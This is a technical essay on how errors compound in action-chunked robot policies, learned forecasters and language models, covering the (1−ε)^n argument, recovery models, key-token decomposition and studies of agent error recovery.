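Zhang and colleagues found the expected pattern in simulations. Chunking raised success rates on a robot-arm task where a low-level controller already kept the arm stable. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse, while noisy demonstrations worked about as well as methods that repeatedly collect expert corrections. The smoothness assumption still limits the result, because a robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches something.

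### How often the stability assumption holds

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, October 2026) tested whether robot tasks damp errors in the way the chunking theorem requires. The twelve simulated tasks included lifting a block, hanging up a tool and opening a drawer. At each of many states, Goyal added a typical error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how the gap between the robot's new path and the original changed. A state counts as stable if the fitted rate of change would at least halve the gap over the measurement window, and as unstable if it would at least double it. The remaining states, including those with too much statistical uncertainty, are unresolved.

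| Window | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 steps | 0–5.5% | 67–96% | 3–31% |
| 8 steps | 0–7% | 14–54% | 40–85% |

The ranges cover the different tasks and sources of states. Stable states were rare with either window, but the share of unstable states depended heavily on the window's length. In the block-lifting demonstrations, 70% of states were unstable over 8 steps and 21% over 24, because differences usually grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

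Letting the policy observe the state and choose again at every step rarely helped. In the ten tasks with a trained policy, some unstable states became unresolved, but hardly any became stable.

These results weaken the case for applying the chunking theorem to such tasks, but they do not refute it. The theorem allows errors to grow at first, as long as they later shrink. The difference leveled off without shrinking, but 24 steps may be too few to see it shrink. Relative commands might also explain the pattern, since one wrong movement would shift every later position by the same amount. The study added only one error at a time, to the arm's movement but not its rotation, and did not measure whether chunk length affected how many tasks the arm completed.

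### From policies to forecasters

The lower bound for imitation does not apply directly to forecasting. In imitation, a policy's errors pass through a real system whose response the learner does not know. A forecaster's rollout applies only G, which the builder can inspect, so the builder can calculate the gain of the complete loop or choose a network that contracts by design. If the true system also contracts in the same metric, requiring the network to contract need not reduce accuracy.

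The problem of missing directions also arises in forecasting, as in the two-thermometer example. The closest equivalent of a noisy demonstration is a simulator run started from a disturbed state. Unlike adding noise to recorded inputs, this shows the true response to the disturbance.

The guarantee for action chunks does not apply to a forecaster that predicts ten states in one call. During an action chunk, the real system damps the error before the policy is called again. No real system runs between the forecaster's calls, so any damping has to come from the network itself. Making fewer calls may still improve the forecast, for the reasons in the section on longer time steps, but the real system's stability does not guarantee an improvement.

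When a robot uses a learned forecast to choose its actions, a proof that the forecast's errors stay bounded covers only the predicted future. The robot's real path still depends on how the real system responds to those actions.

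## Error accumulation in language models

In the forecasts discussed so far, an error was a distance that each step multiplied by some factor, but this does not carry over directly to text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Suppose the procedure always picks the most likely token, and the top two have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499. A tiny change inside the model then either leaves the choice unchanged or causes a different token to be picked. The derivative of the choice is zero on both sides of the switch, so it cannot be used to predict the jump.

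Earlier tokens also stay in the context, the text that serves as the model's input at each step. If two runs differ in one token, that difference stays in their contexts, so their states never converge as two temperatures do, even if the difference soon stops mattering. There is no obvious way to measure how wrong a text is. According to *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), distances between contexts, or between the vectors that represent them, generally do not measure error on a task. For example, "The total is 40" and "The total is 41" are nearly the same text, but at most one is right.

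We can still study the probability that the text is wrong, which can grow or shrink gradually.

### The (1 − ε)^n argument

The best-known case against long generated texts comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who presented it at a debate in March 2023 on a slide about "doomed" autoregressive models. In a post about the talk, LeCun considered the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. If this probability is ε at every step, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

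$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the error rate ε is 1% per token, the formula implies that half of all answers have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, or after about 700 if ε is 0.1%. According to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But he repeated the conclusion at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

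The probability that a text has no errors is the product, over all steps, of the probability that each step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct. If that probability is 1 − ε at every step, the probability of an error-free text of n steps is exactly (1 − ε)^n. The formula doesn't require errors to be independent, because what happens after the first error doesn't affect this probability.

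The formula is even less accurate when error rates differ between tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. The average error rate at the start is 1%, so the formula predicts that 13% of texts will be free of errors after 200 steps. The true share is 51%, because all the texts for the easy tasks and about 2% of those for the hard ones are still free of errors.

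The same formula can support optimism, because a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model completes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the score on a short test but lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

### Recovery as the counterpart of contraction

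Now let the text be in one of two states, correct or in error. At each step a correct text goes wrong with probability ε, and a text in error recovers with probability r. Recovery might mean that the model notices a wrong sum and redoes it. If $w_t$ is the chance of being in error after t steps, then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-r)\,w_t + \varepsilon\,(1-w_t) \;\le\; (1-r)\,w_t + \varepsilon$$

The right-hand side is the error recurrence again, with 1 − r as the gain. If the text starts out correct, with an ε of 1% and an r of 20%, the chance of being in error never exceeds 0.01/0.2, or 5%. Whatever the starting state, the chance settles at ε/(ε + r), which is 4.8%. The gap in this chance between a run that begins in error and one that begins correct is multiplied by 0.79 at each step, so it falls below one percentage point after 20 steps. The probabilities contract in this way even if the texts themselves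 do not converge, but the result assumes that the chance of recovery depends only on whether the text is in error now.

In the same example, the chance of 200 steps without a single error is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. This figure is relevant when any error is final, as when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) sends a payment or deletes a file, or when a program needs an exact copy of a long key. The 4.8% share of time in error is relevant when the model can correct errors before its output is used. In a long calculation that the model may revise, the result after step 200 is correct in about 95% of runs, although 87% of runs had an error at some step. The 4.8% also applies to work in which each part is used separately, such as broadcast captions.

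Many tasks fall between the two, because an error can be repaired for a while and then becomes permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with a third state, failure, that a run cannot leave. In its example, a correct run picks up an error with probability 3% per step, and a run in error fails with probability 5% per step. These rates imply that the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps is 11% without recovery, 59% if 20% of runs in error recover at each step, and 77% if half do. With recovery, the share still falls exponentially in the long run, but much more slowly.

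Error accumulation also depends on the kind of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives separate recovery rates to malformed commands, which the software rejects, and to well-formed but mistaken ones, which run silently. If both kinds occur equally often, but an agent corrects 50% of the first kind and 5% of the second at each step, it spends ten times as long in silent errors as in rejected commands.

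### Growth with the length of the text

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a learner that copies an expert's decisions, much as a language model copies human text. They proved that the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps. The growth is quadratic because each step is a new chance to go wrong, and a first mistake can spoil every step after it. With a 0.1% chance of a first mistake per step and no recovery, a run of 100 steps contains about 5 wrong steps on average, and a run of 200 about 19. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions, because here each wrong step adds at most 1 to the total loss, however wrong it is.

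In some situations, error need not grow with sequence length. Simchowitz and colleagues credit this result to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), who analysed training with log-loss, the usual loss for language models. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its sum over a sequence measures the probability the model gave to the whole sequence, so training penalises a departure anywhere in it.

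The limit on a learner's error can be independent of sequence length. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a million candidate rules and picks one that reproduces 10,000 demonstrations perfectly. With 99% confidence, that rule departs from the expert somewhere in at most 0.2% of sequences, because a rule that departed more often would very likely have failed to match at least one demonstration. This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps unless longer sequences need more complicated rules, which would give the learner more candidates to rule out. The argument also doesn't cover sequences unlike the demonstrations.

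Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, is more pessimistic. An output is acceptable if its distance from a reference answer is within some tolerance, and the distance may ignore harmless differences such as paraphrase. If each step has probability at least ε of pushing the output past that tolerance, an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon L}$. The proof assumes that adding text never brings an output closer to the reference, which rules out recovery. It also requires a minimum ε that holds at every step, which a fully specified task may not have. The result extends LeCun's formula to looser standards of correctness, but keeps the two assumptions that critics dispute.

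Majumdar also argues that errors do less harm in code, where tokens depend mainly on their neighbors, than in poetry, where they depend on the whole text. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. For poetry, the theorem shows that accumulated drift lowers the limit by a factor that shrinks at least exponentially with length. For code, it shows only that the factor shrinks no faster than exponentially, which by the paper's own reasoning is true of every task.

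### Do errors depend on a few key tokens?

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, and a slip in many of them does no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, and n − k others. The chance of a correct text becomes

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

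where the two error rates belong to key and other tokens. If k stops growing at some point and the other tokens become nearly error-free, a longer text is no less reliable.

The formula is hardly controversial, but its predictions for long texts depend mainly on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with length. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other tokens are never wrong, the whole text has a 40% chance of being correct. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is still 40% if k stays at 90, but it falls to 6% if k grows with the square root of the length and to 0.01% if k remains 9% of the text. The other tokens also have to be extremely reliable. In the 10,000-token text with 90 key tokens, an error rate of 0.01% among the others would lower the chance from 40% to 15%.

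The main evidence is an earlier finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. But if that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, and the decay is still exponential, at a lower rate. The finding also concerns which tokens need distant context to be predictable, and those may not be the ones whose errors ruin an answer. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. This shows that a model's errors vary between attempts, but it does not show how k changes with length. As Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so decay slower than exponential remains a hypothesis.

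### Whether earlier mistakes cause later ones

Success rates on long tasks can fall even if earlier errors do not make later ones more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, at a certain length, accuracy on repetitive tasks drops more sharply than it would if errors were independent. But its score counts only error-free sequences, so it does not measure what happens after an error, and the drop may come from length alone.

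Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by rewriting the model's history. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers, making a chosen share of them wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error did not count twice.

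More errors in the history led to lower accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone was no longer a problem. They still did worse after a history of mistakes. In terms of the two-state model, ε rises once errors have occurred. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

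Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which write out intermediate work before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so each turn started almost afresh. Instructing models to recheck their totals was much less effective, partly because the rechecking contained errors and filled up the context.

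Reasoning does not protect a model from every earlier mistake, though. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these drafts before solving it. The table shows average accuracy (%) across four sets of competition mathematics problems, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
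|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 62 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 21 |

The two strongest models lost only 2 or 3 points, a small drop for sets of 10 to 21 problems each. The smaller open models lost far more, and stating that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, attempts made with a wrong draft resembled that draft more than attempts made without one did. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

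The two experiments probably had different results because a wrong draft of the same problem suggests a method, which a model can keep even if it rejects the answer. In the running total, an old wrong sum contains no information about how to add the next number. This is a good reason to retry a failed problem in a clean context, at least with weaker models.

### Recovery in practice

Agents sometimes recover from errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents operating desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, the recovery rate was 44% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 53% for Kimi K2.5 and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

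Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but many errors lasted until the recording ended. A single recovery rate cannot explain both findings. At 20% per step, an agent would recover from 99% of its errors within 20 steps. Agents seem to fix some errors almost at once and others hardly ever. The chance of avoiding a permanent error therefore still decays exponentially, but more slowly than the chance of avoiding any error. If 1% of steps go wrong and 45% of those errors are permanent, an agent has about a 41% chance of avoiding a permanent error for 200 steps, compared with 13% for avoiding errors altogether.

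Task outcomes fit this account. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none, so one lasting error was about as harmful as several. Part of the difference may come from task difficulty, since easier tasks make both recovery and success more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises the same caution about most studies of agents, and treats experiments that alter the history, such as the running-totals experiment, as better evidence of cause.

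External checks can raise the recovery rate. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information, such as the result of running a program. But in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on what retrying until a check passes can achieve. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and the model may try each step up to 12 times. If 0.02% of the accepted results are wrong, the probability that all 100 steps are correct is at least 95.6%. If 1% are wrong, this minimum falls to 36%. More retries cannot raise it much, because they only help when the check rejects a result. The system needs a more accurate check, or a way to repair a wrong result after accepting it.
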